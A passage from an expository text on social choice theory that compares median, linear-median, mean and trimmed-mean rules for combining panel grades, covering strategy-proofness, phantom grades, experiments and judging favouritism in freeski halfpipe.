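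When there are two middle grades, Balinski and Laraki choose the lower because they want the rule to reward consensus. Suppose four judges give one wine 6, 7, 7 and 8, and another 4, 5, 9 and 10. All of the first wine's grades lie strictly between the second wine's middle grades, 5 and 9. In such cases, Balinski and Laraki think the wine the judges agree about should get the higher final grade. With the lower middle grade, the first wine gets a 7 and the second a 5. With the upper, the first still gets a 7, but the second gets a 9. They prove that the lower middle grade is the only middlemost rule that always rewards consensus in this way.

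The choice of the lower middle grade over the upper one reflects a preference about outcomes, since both are equally strategy-proof. The lower grade disadvantages items that divide opinion. A performance that gets two 3s and two 8s receives a 3, so a competition that wants to find daring work might reasonably choose the upper grade.

### What any non-manipulable rule must do

The median passes the test, but an organiser may want to know which features of a rule she can change without failing it. Dietrich and List consider panels that judge several issues at once, which might be several items or several qualities of one item. Their Theorem 2 covers rules that accept every consistent set of judgements a grader might submit. If nobody can ever manipulate such a rule, it must have these properties:

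- **Issuewise independence.** The result on each issue depends only on the judgements about that issue.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity.** If a grader changes his judgement to match the current result, the result stays the same.

The mean lacks reinforcement monotonicity. If two graders write 10 and 20, the mean is 15, but if the first grader then changes his 10 to 15, the mean rises to 17.5. So a grader who sincerely thinks 15 is right, and whose colleague writes 20, can get a result of 15 by writing 10 instead. The same incentive to misreport exists under any rule where changing a grade to match the current result changes that result.

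Without independence, a grader can sometimes manipulate the result. Suppose he can raise one item's result from $a$ to $b$ just by changing what he writes about another item. If he thinks the first item deserves more than $a$, he gains by making the change. If he thinks it deserves $a$ or less, he gains by undoing the change when the result is $b$.

This rules out an adjustment that an organiser might think harmless. Suppose she corrects for strict and lenient graders by shifting each grader's marks so that they average 5, then takes the median for each item. A grader thinks that one item deserves a 7 and another a 5. His marks average 6, so she shifts them down to 6 and 4. If his two colleagues' adjusted marks for the first item are 4 and 9, its median is 6. But if he gives the second item a 3, his marks already average 5, so his 7 is not adjusted and the first item's median is 7. He can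 therefore raise one item's grade by marking down another, even though the rule ends by taking a median.

Theorem 2 gives necessary conditions, but a rule can meet both and still not be strategy-proof. Consider a rule that returns the most common grade and settles ties in favour of the lower one. With grades of 2, 2, 8, 8 and 9, the result is 2. The grader who wrote 9 can raise the result to 8 by writing 8 instead. Dietrich and List therefore replace reinforcement monotonicity with two more demanding conditions. If a grader's judgement moves closer to the result, the result must not change. If a grader who agreed with the result changes his judgement, the result must not move further in that direction than he did. Together with independence, these conditions are necessary and sufficient for strategy-proofness. The median and the other order functions satisfy them all. Hervé Moulin had already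 described a wider family of strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences in 1980.

### Peer review

Noothigattu and colleagues arrived at the median while working on a different problem. Reviewers for a scientific conference score each paper on several criteria and also give an overall recommendation, but they weigh the criteria differently. A few reviewers may reject a very original paper for its thin experiments when most of the field would have welcomed it. Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning a single function $f$ from all the reviews to turn criterion scores into a recommendation, and replacing each reviewer's own recommendation with $f$'s. If one paper scores at least as high as another on every criterion, $f$ must give it at least as high a recommendation.

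They choose the $f$ that fits the reviewers' recommendations best, and there are many ways to measure the fit. If reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$ the scores $\mathbf{x}_{ia}$ and the recommendation $y_{ia}$, they minimise

$$\left\{\sum_i \Big[\sum_a |y_{ia} - f(\mathbf{x}_{ia})|^p\Big]^{q/p}\right\}^{1/q}.$$

The exponent $p$ determines how the errors on one reviewer's papers combine, and $q$ determines how the totals for different reviewers combine. Setting both to 2 gives ordinary least squares.

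They impose three axioms to choose the exponents. Consensus requires that if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, $f$ gives that recommendation too. Efficiency requires that if one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as the corresponding ones for another paper, its result is at least as high. Strategyproofness requires that no reviewer can bring the results closer to her own recommendations by misreporting them. Only $p = q = 1$, which adds up the absolute errors, satisfies all three.

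Every other choice breaks at least one axiom. Any $q$ above 1 gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, as in the example of the reviewer who reports a 2. With $q = 1$ and $p = 2$, a paper with recommendations of 2, 0 and 0 can get 0.25 while one with 0, 1 and 0 gets 0.30, so the paper with the better reviews gets the lower score. With $q = 1$ and an infinite $p$, $f$ can return a different value from the one two reviewers agree on for a paper.

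The median appears because it minimises the sum of absolute distances. If every reviewer reads every paper and they all agree on the criterion scores, then with $p = q = 1$ the result for each paper is the median of its recommendations, or the lower of the two middle ones if their number is even.

Those two assumptions do not hold at a real conference. Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where almost every paper had between three and five reviews. The conference had accepted 649 of the papers. When the method selected the same number, 79.2 per cent of its choices matched the conference's, so it would have replaced about 135 accepted papers with rejected ones. This comparison shows that the method is neither trivial nor wildly different from normal practice, but it is not evidence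 about manipulation. The strategyproofness axiom also covers only the overall recommendations, so a reviewer who wants a paper accepted can inflate its scores for originality and technical quality, which $f$ will turn into a higher recommendation.

### In the laboratory

To test whether people behave as the proofs suggest, experimenters can assign each subject an ideal result and pay them more the closer the group's decision comes to it. The experimenters then know what each subject wants. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, used this method to test whether people vote sincerely when the mean of their votes decides how much of a public good to provide. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, cite that experiment among the evidence that people vote for extremes when the best strategy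 is easy to work out.

In Puppe and Rollmann's own experiment, groups of five divided a fixed budget among three projects. Some groups used the mean of the proposals, and others used the median for each project, scaled so that the amounts added up to the budget. Each subject voted in three rounds knowing everyone's ideal division and in five knowing only his own.

Under the mean, subjects mostly exaggerated as predicted when the best strategy was easy to see, and less reliably when it was not. Under the scaled median, a larger share of votes was truthful, though smaller than Puppe and Rollmann had expected from the theory. In two of the four sets of ideals they used, one subject held the middle position on all three projects, and that subject mostly voted truthfully. The others often submitted a vote that served them just as well as the truth, which is possible when a strategy is only weakly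 dominant.

Because of the scaling, the rule is not perfectly strategy-proof, as an example from Puppe and Rollmann shows. Five people want to divide 100 units, and the project medians of their truthful proposals are 10, 10 and 60. These add up to 80, so the rule scales them up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. One member wants 20, 20 and 60. If she proposes 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to exactly what she wants. In the other two sets of ideals, one subject had an opportunity like this, but nobody used it. People do not always exploit an opportunity that takes some arithmetic to find, although graders with more practice or more at stake might.

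The scaled median also left the groups better off in total, whether or not the subjects knew one another's ideals. The difference came from how people actually voted, because Puppe and Rollmann had picked ideals for which the most natural equilibrium gave the same allocation under both rules. The median likely did better because every misjudged vote moves a mean, while many don't change a median.

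Strategy-proofness means that a grader never does worse by reporting truthfully, but graders may still report something else. If they expect the wrong thing of one another, the median can still be a bad grade. Suppose five graders all think a performance deserves an 8 but all write 3. The median is 3, and no grader can change it alone, so none gains by switching to 8. Rollmann notes in *Voting over Resource Allocation* that the median has many such equilibria, some of them bad for everyone, whereas the mean has only one when there is a single amount to decide, and it is efficient.

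Louis and colleagues compared people's votes with the resulting decision. Groups of three chose a number from 0 to 100, using either the mean or a rule called Median Approval. Under Median Approval, each person approves a range of numbers, and the result is the median of all the approvals. The two rules should give the same result in equilibrium, and in the experiment the results were very similar. Subjects had approved the winning number about 80 per cent of the time under Median Approval, whereas their votes under the mean were on average a third of the scale away from the result.

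Each subject could then propose a revision, and the computer carried out one of the three proposals at random. Subjects would have earned the most by proposing their own ideal, but they compromised between that and the group's decision, giving the decision about 30 per cent of the weight after Median Approval and about 10 per cent after the mean. People who had to exaggerate their disagreement seem less willing to accept the result afterwards. An ordinary median might not do as well as Median Approval, because a range of numbers is much more likely to include the winner than a single grade is to match it.

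## The full family of strategy-proof rules and the case for the middle

Every order function is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, but so are many other rules. Hervé Moulin described the whole family in 1980. His description gives an organiser a practical way to design a rule, by adding a few grades of her own to the panel's before taking the median.

### Phantom grades

The added grades are phantom grades, which the organiser fixes before anyone reports. Moulin's theorem covers rules that treat all graders alike and use only their reported ideals. Such a rule is strategy-proof for single-peaked preferences if and only if there are $n+1$ phantoms $\alpha_0 \le \alpha_1 \le \dots \le \alpha_n$ such that

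$$\text{final grade} = \operatorname{med}(r_1,\dots,r_n,\ \alpha_0,\dots,\alpha_n).$$

The list has $2n+1$ entries, an odd number, so it has a single middle grade even when the panel doesn't.

Organisers usually want the result to be efficient too, meaning that no other grade would suit one grader better without suiting another worse. Efficiency requires the lowest phantom to be at the bottom of the scale and the highest at the top, where they cancel out and leave $n-1$ phantoms. If the lowest phantom were at 3 instead, five graders who all wrote 2 would get a 3, which none of them wants. Arribillaga and Massó (2014) point out in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* that, for single-peaked preferences, the efficient rules in the family are exactly those that return any grade the whole panel agrees on.

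Here is what different phantoms do to the panel of 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Four phantoms | Final grade | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | lowest grade |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 6 | fourth highest |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 7 | plain median |
| 0, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | second highest |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 9 | highest grade |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | always 5, unless all the graders are on the same side of it |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 6 | linear median |

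In general, $k-1$ phantoms at the bottom and $n-k$ at the top produce the $k$th highest grade.

All these rules are strategy-proof because, to a grader, the phantoms are just extra colleagues whose grades he can't change. The three-case proof for the median of an odd panel therefore still applies.

To prove the other half of the theorem, that no other rules qualify, suppose a strategy-proof rule returns 5 when one grader writes 7. If he writes 10 instead, the result must stay at 5. If it rose, some grader with an ideal of 7 would gain by writing 10, since a single-peaked preference can rank any grade above 5 ahead of 5. If it fell, a grader with an ideal of 10 would gain by writing 7. The organiser can therefore raise every grade above the result to 10 and lower every grade below it to 0 without changing the result.

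If no grader wrote the result, it can depend only on how many grades were above it. Let $\alpha_k$ be the result when $k$ graders write 10 and the rest write 0. When the result is $\alpha_k$, $k$ real grades are above it and $n-k$ are below. Of the other phantoms, $k$ are at or below it and $n-k$ are at or above it. That puts $n$ entries on each side, so $\alpha_k$ is the median of the combined list. A similar count works when a grader did write the result.

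The theorem covers only rules based on reported ideals, which excludes some other strategy-proof rules. Arribillaga and Massó give the example of a rule that asks each person which end of the scale he prefers and returns the majority's choice. Nobody gains by lying, but a panel that unanimously wants a 6 gets a 0 or a 10. Dropping the requirement to treat graders equally enlarges the family much more. The organiser then chooses a fixed grade for each possible subset of graders, so a panel of five needs 32 fixed grades instead of six.

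Phantoms offer another way to handle even panels. If the organiser adds a single phantom at 5 and takes the median of all five entries, a performance with two 3s and two 8s gets a 5 instead of a 3 or an 8. When the two middle grades are both above 5, the rule returns the lower one, and when both are below 5, it returns the upper one. This middlemost rule is strategy-proof, unlike Galton's average of the two middle grades.

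### Why Balinski and Laraki admit only order functions

Balinski and Laraki prove that the order functions are the only strategy-proof grading rules, which seems to contradict Moulin. The difference comes from one of their axioms, which requires the final grade to rise if every grader raises his grade.

A phantom inside the scale breaks this requirement. With phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8, grades of 2, 3, 8, 8 and 9 give a result of 6. If all five graders add a point, the grades become 3, 4, 9, 9 and 10, but the result is still 6. The same can happen with any phantom $\alpha_k$ inside the scale. If $k$ graders are slightly above it and the others slightly below, the result is $\alpha_k$, and it doesn't change if everyone raises their grade by a small enough amount. To satisfy the axiom, the organiser has to put all the phantoms at the ends of the scale, which leaves only the order functions.

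The axiom is attractive for a competition, where it is odd to give two skaters the same grade if every judge prefers the second to the first. But a tie is the worst that can happen, since the final grade never falls when graders raise theirs. Jennings (2010), in *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, drops the axiom because of polarised panels. If every grade is a 0 or a 10, an order function also returns a 0 or a 10, and it may be more useful to know how many graders were on each side.

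Balinski and Laraki have another reason for keeping to order functions. They prove that, among the rules that satisfy their axioms, only order functions give equivalent results when the organiser translates one grading scale faithfully into another. An organiser using verbal grades could still add a phantom at "Good" and take the median. But she couldn't space her phantoms evenly, because she has no way to tell whether "Good" is halfway between "Mediocre" and "Excellent".

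### Who can raise the result and who can lower it

All order functions, including those that return the highest and lowest grades, are equally strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness is no reason to prefer the middle. To make the case for the middle, Balinski and Laraki consider graders who simply want to push the result up or down.

Under the $k$th order function, a grader can raise the result only if his grade is at or below it, and can lower it only if his grade is at or above it. If the grades all differ and none is at an end of the scale, $n-k+1$ graders can raise the result and $k$ can lower it. The grader whose grade is the result counts in both groups, so the total is $n+1$. Under the mean, every grader can do both, so the total is $2n$. Balinski and Laraki prove that among the rules satisfying their axioms, only the order functions have a worst-case total as low as $n+1$.

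This total doesn't distinguish the median from the highest grade, so they add a second measure. Suppose a grader wants to raise the result with probability $\lambda$ and to lower it with probability $1-\lambda$. If $\mu^+(r)$ graders can raise the result for a set of grades $r$, and $\mu^-(r)$ can lower it, the probability that a randomly chosen grader can push it the way he wants is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mu^+(r) + (1-\lambda)\,\mu^-(r)}{n}.$$

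The largest value this can take, over all sets of grades and all values of $\lambda$, is the rule's "probability of cheating". (In their 2007 paper, Balinski and Laraki use the name "probability of effective-manipulability".) For a fixed set of grades the expression is largest when $\lambda$ is 0 or 1, so for the $k$th order function it comes to

$$\frac{\max(k,\ n-k+1)}{n}.$$

| Rule, for nine graders | Can raise | Can lower | Probability of cheating |
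|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Third highest | 7 | 3 | 7/9 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 5/9 |
| Seventh highest | 3 | 7 | 7/9 |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Mean | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The median's advantage over the other order functions depends on the organiser not knowing which way the partisans lean. If they were equally likely to push up or down, every order function would score 5/9. If she knew that they always push up, as judges might for competitors from their own country, the seventh highest grade would be safer, because only three graders could raise it, compared with five for the median. But seven could lower it, so the median is the cautious choice if she could be wrong about the direction of the bias.

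Balinski and Laraki also give reasons for choosing the middle that are unrelated to cheating. Only middlemost rules always return the grade that a majority of the panel gave, when there is one. They also minimise the graders' total discontent, if each grader's discontent is the distance between his grade and the result. This holds for measures of distance other than the difference in points. For example, the step from 98 to 99 can count as five times the step from 75 to 76, as long as all the graders measure distance in the same way.

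The probability of cheating, like the counts it is built on, does not measure how far the result moves. An organiser who worries more about the size of a distortion than about how many people can cause one needs a different measure, which leads to a different rule.

### Evenly spaced phantoms

Jennings proposed the linear median, which uses $n-1$ phantoms spaced evenly over the scale. If the scale runs from 0 to $L$, they are at

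$$\frac{L}{n},\ \frac{2L}{n},\ \dots,\ \frac{(n-1)L}{n}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, the result is the largest number $x$ for which at least $x$ per cent of the graders gave a grade of $x$ or higher.

No grader can move this result by more than $L/n$. The other graders' grades and the phantoms together make a list of $2n-2$ entries, and, as with the plain median, a grader can only move the result between the middle two. These two entries are neighbours in the list, so no phantom lies strictly between them. Since the phantoms and the ends of the scale are spaced at intervals of $L/n$, the two entries are at most $L/n$ apart.

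Consider the split panel, where four colleagues write 2, 3, 8 and 9. The phantoms are at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the fifth grader writes 5, the full list is

$$2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ \mathbf{5},\ 6,\ 8,\ 8,\ 9.$$

If he writes 10 instead, it is

$$2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ \mathbf{6},\ 8,\ 8,\ 9,\ 10.$$

His exaggeration moves the result from 5 to 6, whereas the plain median would have risen to 8. By writing 0 he could lower the result to 4, so he can move it within a two-point range, the same as under the mean.

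With a strategy-proof rule, an organiser can therefore promise competitors before the event that no one grader will move a final grade by more than $L/n$. Jennings proves that she can't promise a lower limit under any rule that returns the common grade when all the graders agree. Suppose they all write 0 and then switch to $L$ one at a time. The result must go from 0 to $L$ in $n$ steps, so at least one step must be $L/n$ or longer. He also proves that no other strategy-proof rule does as well. When every grader but one has written either 0 or $L$, the remaining grader can move the result from one phantom to the next. The most that one grader can move the result is therefore the widest gap between neighbouring phantoms, counting the ends of the scale, and even spacing makes that gap as small as possible.

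The linear median, however, is as bad as the mean when judged by the probability of cheating. Suppose five graders write 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The result is 0.5, and any of the five could raise it to at least 2 by writing 10, so the probability of cheating is 1. The plain median does better on Balinski and Laraki's measure because fewer graders can move it in a given direction, while the linear median does better on Jennings's measure because no grader can move it far.

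Jennings considered the average effect of one grader as well as the largest possible effect. The rule that minimises the average effect puts all its phantoms at a single grade, which a grader is equally likely to be above or below. If that grade is 7, a panel of five gives a 7 unless all five grade above it or all five grade below it, so 15 out of 16 items get a 7. Jennings says this reduces a lone grader's influence only by "completely ruining the expressiveness" of the rule, and low influence is useful only if the result still reflects what the panel thinks.

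### What the linear median costs

On the split panel with the partisan's 10, the linear median returns a 6, which nobody gave. Three of the five graders think this is too low, so it fails Galton's majority test. An order function always returns a grade that someone on the panel gave.

The linear median can also give a partisan more power than the plain median when the panel agrees. If four colleagues write 6, 7, 7 and 8, the fifth grader cannot move the plain median, but he can lower the linear median from 7 to 6. That one-point range is still half what he would have under the mean.

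The problem is greatest near the ends of the scale. If all five graders give more than 8, all four phantoms are below their grades and the result is the lowest real grade. A performance with 9, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 and 10 gets a 9, and if the grader who gave 9 gives 0 instead, the result drops to 8. The plain median would be 9.5 in both cases. If all five grades are below 2, the result is the highest of them. The linear median is therefore a poor choice for competitions whose entrants are nearly all good, unless the organiser can change the scale to spread the grades out.

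It also needs a scale on which a point means the same everywhere, and graders who use it that way. Jennings suggests asking for an "approval rating" from 0 to 100. He worries that Americans will treat it like a school mark, where 75 is acceptable and 50 is a fail.

In return, the linear median does better than the plain median when some graders don't have single-peaked preferences. Arribillaga and Massó call rule A more manipulable than rule B if every preference that lets a grader gain by misreporting under B also lets him gain under A, and some other preferences let him gain only under A. By this standard, the plain median of three or more graders is among the most manipulable rules in Moulin's family, and the linear median is less manipulable.

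For example, suppose one of three graders wants a 10 and prefers higher grades to lower ones, except that he would rather see a 0 than a 2 because a total failure would be re-examined. His colleagues write 0 and 2. Under the plain median, he gets a 2 if he writes 10 and a 0 if he writes 0, so he misreports. Under the linear median, with phantoms at 3⅓ and 6⅔, writing 10 gets him 3⅓, which he prefers to both. A report of 10 always keeps the result at 3⅓ or above, so his preference for a 0 over a 2 never gives him a reason to misreport.

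The linear median doesn't help with every such preference. The committee member who wants full funding or nothing, and for whom 5 is the worst result, still gains by writing 0 when his colleagues write 2 and 5, because that lowers the result from 5 to 3⅓.

### One curve for every panel size

An organiser who loses a judge needs a new set of phantoms. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule for all panel sizes with a single increasing function $g$, called a grading curve. If a share $s$ of the graders give the top grade and the rest give the bottom grade, the final grade is $g(s)$. The phantoms for a panel of $n$ are then $g(0), g(1/n), g(2/n), \dots, g(1)$.

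For any other set of grades, the organiser looks for the largest grade $y$ that satisfies

$$g(\text{share of graders who wrote } y \text{ or more}) \ \geq\ y.$$

The linear median's curve is a straight line. The plain median's curve stays at the bottom of the scale until $s$ reaches one half and then jumps to the top, which is why one grader can sometimes make such a large difference. A curve that rises steeply over a short range, without jumping, gives a rule between the two.

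Jennings and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof rule that treats graders equally is consistent exactly when it uses the same curve for every panel size. Under a consistent rule, if two separate panels would each give an item a 7, the merged panel also gives it a 7. This matters to a competition that divides a large jury into smaller groups and doesn't want the division to change grades on which the groups agree.

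They also show that the linear median, the rule given by the straight line, is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional. A rule is proportional if, whenever every grader gives either the lowest or the highest grade, the result divides the scale in proportion to the number giving each. On a scale from 0 to 10, three 10s and two 0s must give a 6. The proof is short because a strategy-proof rule is fully determined by its results when everyone gives an extreme grade, and proportionality specifies those results. An earlier proof by Freeman and colleagues, for dividing a budget, also assumed equal treatment and continuity, but Jennings and colleagues show that neither is necessary.

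Whether proportionality is desirable depends on what the grades are for. If three experts think a bridge is perfectly safe and two think it will collapse, a grade of 6 reflects the panel's disagreement better than a 10 does. But no expert thinks the bridge deserves a 6, and an inspector deciding whether to open it may prefer to see all five grades.

The linear median can also be defended as an accurate summary. The mean always minimises the sum of squared distances to the graders' ideals, but it isn't strategy-proof. Jennings proves that, among strategy-proof rules, the linear median minimises this sum on average if ideals are spread uniformly over the scale. For other distributions he derives other curves. If the frequency of grades on a ten-point scale is proportional to the square of the grade, their average is 7.5 and the best phantoms for a panel of five are at about 3.9, 6.1, 7.7 and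 8.9. These phantoms give a better summary of typical panels, but the gap below the lowest one is 3.9 points, so the organiser can no longer promise that no grader can move a result by more than two points.

### Averaging when everyone games it

The linear median also turns up in a place where nobody chose it. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, study people who each submit a number between 0 and 1, knowing that the result will be the average. The submissions may carry different weights. They prove that all equilibria lead to the same result, and that with equal weights it is

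$$\operatorname{med}\!\left(b_1,\dots,b_n,\ \tfrac{1}{n},\tfrac{2}{n},\dots,\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right),$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are the voters' ideals. This is the linear median of what they really want.

In equilibrium, anyone who wants a higher result must already have submitted 1, or he would raise his number. Anyone who wants a lower result must have submitted 0. If nobody's ideal equals the result, the average is the share of people who submitted 1, which has to be one of the fractions $k/n$. If somebody's ideal does equal the result, he can submit a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the result there.

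Renault and Trannoy's example has four people with ideals of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In equilibrium the first two submit 0 and the others submit 1, and the average is 0.5. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.5 is the median of the four ideals and the phantoms 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For three people choosing a number from 0 to 100, the phantoms are 33⅓ and 66⅔, which explains why Louis and colleagues found limits at those values.

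An organiser who expects her graders to game the mean can therefore adopt the linear median and get the same result from truthful grades. The graders no longer have to predict one another's reports, and she can see what grades they wanted. With unequal weights, the equilibrium is still a median with phantoms, but the phantoms lie at the graders' cumulative weights, counted from the grader with the highest ideal, so the organiser can calculate them only after seeing the order of the ideals.

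In *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, Renault and Trannoy (2011) study how much strategic grading distorts the average. In a large group whose average ideal is 0.5, the equilibrium result lies within about 0.21 of that average, while the median ideal could be almost anywhere on the scale. They give 0.21 as the largest distortion for any average ideal, but the distortion can reach 0.25. If half the group want 0 and half want slightly more than 0.5, the average ideal is about 0.25, but the result is 0.5 because the second half all submit 1.

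The equilibrium assumes that people know one another's ideals, although Renault and Trannoy report that in large groups the result is the same when they don't. A more serious doubt is whether people go to the extremes. Renault and Trannoy point to the French training tax, which firms can divide among colleges and other institutions as they like. The overall division is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, which fits the theory but would also happen if each firm had a favourite college. Renault and Trannoy also note that in Marchese and Montefiori's experiment, where the ideals were known, misreporting was not strong and the results fell between the sincere average and the equilibrium. Real graders under the mean may therefore produce something between an average and a linear median, and the organiser won't know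 how close the result is to either.

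## Averages that drop the highest and lowest grades

Many panels drop the highest and the lowest grade and average the rest, a rule statisticians call a trimmed mean. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues call it the Olympic average in *Voting with Rank Dependent Scoring Rules*, after its use in diving and skating. The rule is easy to explain, but a biased grader's score still affects the result even when the rule drops it, because it determines which other grades the rule keeps.

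### What one grader can do

Suppose a panel of $n$ graders drops its highest and lowest grades. One grader gives $r$, and the others give $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_{n-1}$.

- If $r$ is below $x_1$, the rule drops $r$ and $x_{n-1}$, and $x_1$ counts.
- If $r$ lies between $x_1$ and $x_{n-1}$, the rule drops those two grades, and $r$ counts.
- If $r$ is above $x_{n-1}$, the rule drops $r$ and $x_1$, and $x_{n-1}$ counts.

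The grades from $x_2$ to $x_{n-2}$ count in every case, so

$$\text{final grade} = \frac{x_2 + \dots + x_{n-2} + \min\big(\max(r,\,x_1),\,x_{n-1}\big)}{n-2}.$$

The most he can move the result is therefore the range of the other grades divided by $n-2$:

$$\frac{x_{n-1}-x_1}{n-2}.$$

A biased grader can still shift the average when the rule drops his grade. If his four colleagues give 6, 7, 7 and 8 and he gives a 0, the rule drops the 0 and the 8, and the remaining grades average 6.67. If he gives a 10, the rule drops the 10 and the 6, and the remaining grades average 7.33. An honest 7 would have produced an average of 7.

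The table compares the three rules for five graders on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results within his reach if the others give 6, 7, 7, 8 | 5.6 to 7.6 | 6.67 to 7.33 | 7 only |
| Results within his reach if the others give 2, 3, 8, 9 | 4.4 to 6.4 | 4.33 to 6.67 | 3 to 8 |
| Furthest he could ever move the result | 2 | 3.33 | 10 |

On the split panel, trimming gives the biased grader slightly more power than the mean does, but less than half as much as the median does. With trimming, no grader can move a final grade by more than $L/(n-2)$ on a scale of length $L$. This limit is looser than the mean's $L/n$ but much tighter than the median's $L$.

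As long as a grader stays within the range of his colleagues' grades, each point he adds raises the trimmed mean by $1/(n-2)$ of a point, compared with $1/n$ under the plain mean. Trimming therefore limits a grader who gives a 0 or a 10, but gives more influence to one who biases his grades while staying within that range.

### Exaggerating, alone or with an ally

The trimmed mean is not strategy-proof. Suppose a grader wants a 7 and his colleagues give 5, 6, 7 and 9. If he writes 7, the rule averages 6, 7 and 7, and the result is 6.67. If he writes 8, it averages 6, 7 and 8, and he gets his 7. In general, the report that gives him exactly the final grade $p$ is

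$$r = p + (n-3)(p - \bar{x}'),$$

where $\bar{x}'$ is the average of his colleagues' grades without their highest and lowest. This works only if $r$ lies within the range of their grades. Beyond that range he gains nothing more by exaggerating.

A second grader pushing in the same direction can defeat the rule. Suppose three graders give 6, 7 and 7, and two others also think the work deserves a 7. If one of those two writes 10, the trimmed mean stays at 7. If both write 10, the rule drops one 10 and the other counts in full:

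$$\frac{7+7+10}{3} = 8.$$

The plain mean would also be 8, so trimming has achieved nothing here. The median would still be 7.

### How many grades to drop

An organiser can drop more than one grade at each end. If she drops $t$, the most one grader can move the result is

$$\frac{x_{n-t} - x_t}{n-2t} \qquad (t \ge 1).$$

With $t=0$ the rule is the mean. On an odd panel, dropping all but one grade gives the median, and the formula becomes the gap between the others' two middle grades. As $t$ increases, the grades that limit the biased grader move closer together, but his own grade can make up a larger share of the average. Increasing $t$ usually reduces his influence when the panel agrees, but can increase it when the panel is split.

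When graders are honest, the trimmed mean is less noisy than the median. If five graders make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the standard deviation of the result is about 0.45 points for the mean, 0.48 for the trimmed mean and 0.54 for the median. Dropping one grade at each end thus reduces accuracy only slightly. If graders occasionally make very large mistakes, the trimmed mean can be more accurate than the mean.

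The number of grades to drop should depend on the size of the panel. Goldsmith and colleagues give an example in which tripling every vote changes the winner. In terms of grades, one item gets 2, 2 and 4, and another gets 0, 3 and 4. Dropping the highest and lowest leaves 2 and 3, so the second item wins. If the panel triples, so that three graders give each of those grades, and it still drops only one grade at each end, the first item wins by 2.57 to 2.43. Dropping a fixed share of the grades, here a third at each end, would have kept the second item ahead.

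Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, study trimmed means when every grader tries to steer the result. They find that, unless the panel trims all the way to the median, everyone who wants a different result gives the top or bottom grade, as under the plain mean. This holds in equilibria where no group of graders could all gain by changing their grades together. They consider groups because trimmed means, like the median, have many equilibria when graders can only act alone.

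If $k$ of $n$ graders write 10 and the rest write 0, dropping one grade at each end gives an average of $10(k-1)/(n-2)$, for $k$ from 1 to $n-1$. These values act as phantom grades. When five graders grade strategically, the result is the median of their ideals and the phantom grades 0, 3⅓, 6⅔ and 10. If their ideals are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 6.5 and 8.5, the result is 4 under the mean, 3.33 under the trimmed mean and 2.5 under the median. Trimming brings the result closer to the middle grader's ideal, which helps if the organiser wants a median. If she wants the average of the ideals, 3.9 in this example, the plain mean comes closer even when everyone grades strategically.

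Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students, who voted in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100. The experimenters gave each student an ideal number. The students knew one another's ideals and could change their votes while watching the others'. Most votes were at the ends of the scale under both the mean and the trimmed mean. On average, the result was 17 points from the middle student's ideal under the mean, 13 under the trimmed mean and 2 under the median. These gaps are probably larger than on an ordinary panel, because the experimenters picked ideals for which the rules should give different results. Students with the most extreme ideals exaggerated somewhat less as the trimming increased.

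### Home judges in freeski halfpipe

Professional judges have reputations to protect, which may make them more cautious than students. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) studies freeski halfpipe, in which judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, competitions averaged the scores of five judges. They then switched to six judges, occasionally seven, and dropped the highest and lowest scores. The judges on a panel all come from different countries, so a skier has at most one compatriot on the panel.

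Krumer and colleagues analysed 29,383 scores from before and after the change. Judges gave their compatriots 0.37 points more than the other judges gave for the same run before the change, and 0.13 points more afterwards. In men's events, the judge from the competitor's own country had given the highest score 28 per cent of the time on panels of five, where 20 per cent would be expected without bias. On panels of six this fell to 19 per cent, close to the expected 17.

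A judge who wants to help a compatriot still has a reason to give the highest score, because that score is then dropped and the second-highest stays in the average. But the dropped scores are crossed out in the published results, so anyone can see which judges gave the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation may therefore encourage sincere scoring, and conclude that trimming reduced favouritism.

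The evidence for this is suggestive, but the overall fall in bias of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17, so it could be due to chance. The bias fell clearly in men's finals, from 0.64 to 0.11 points, but hardly at all in women's finals, from 0.48 to 0.47. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the extra judge could by itself explain a fall of at most 20 per cent. From about the 2019/20 season, an automatic alert warned head judges of large gaps between scores, which may also have discouraged favouritism.

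### Figure skating's three rules

Figure skating judges have long given number marks, but until 1998 each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters. A skater's standing then depended on their median place, which was the best place that a majority of judges ranked them at or above. A lone judge had little power over the median place, but this method made one skater's result depend on the others.

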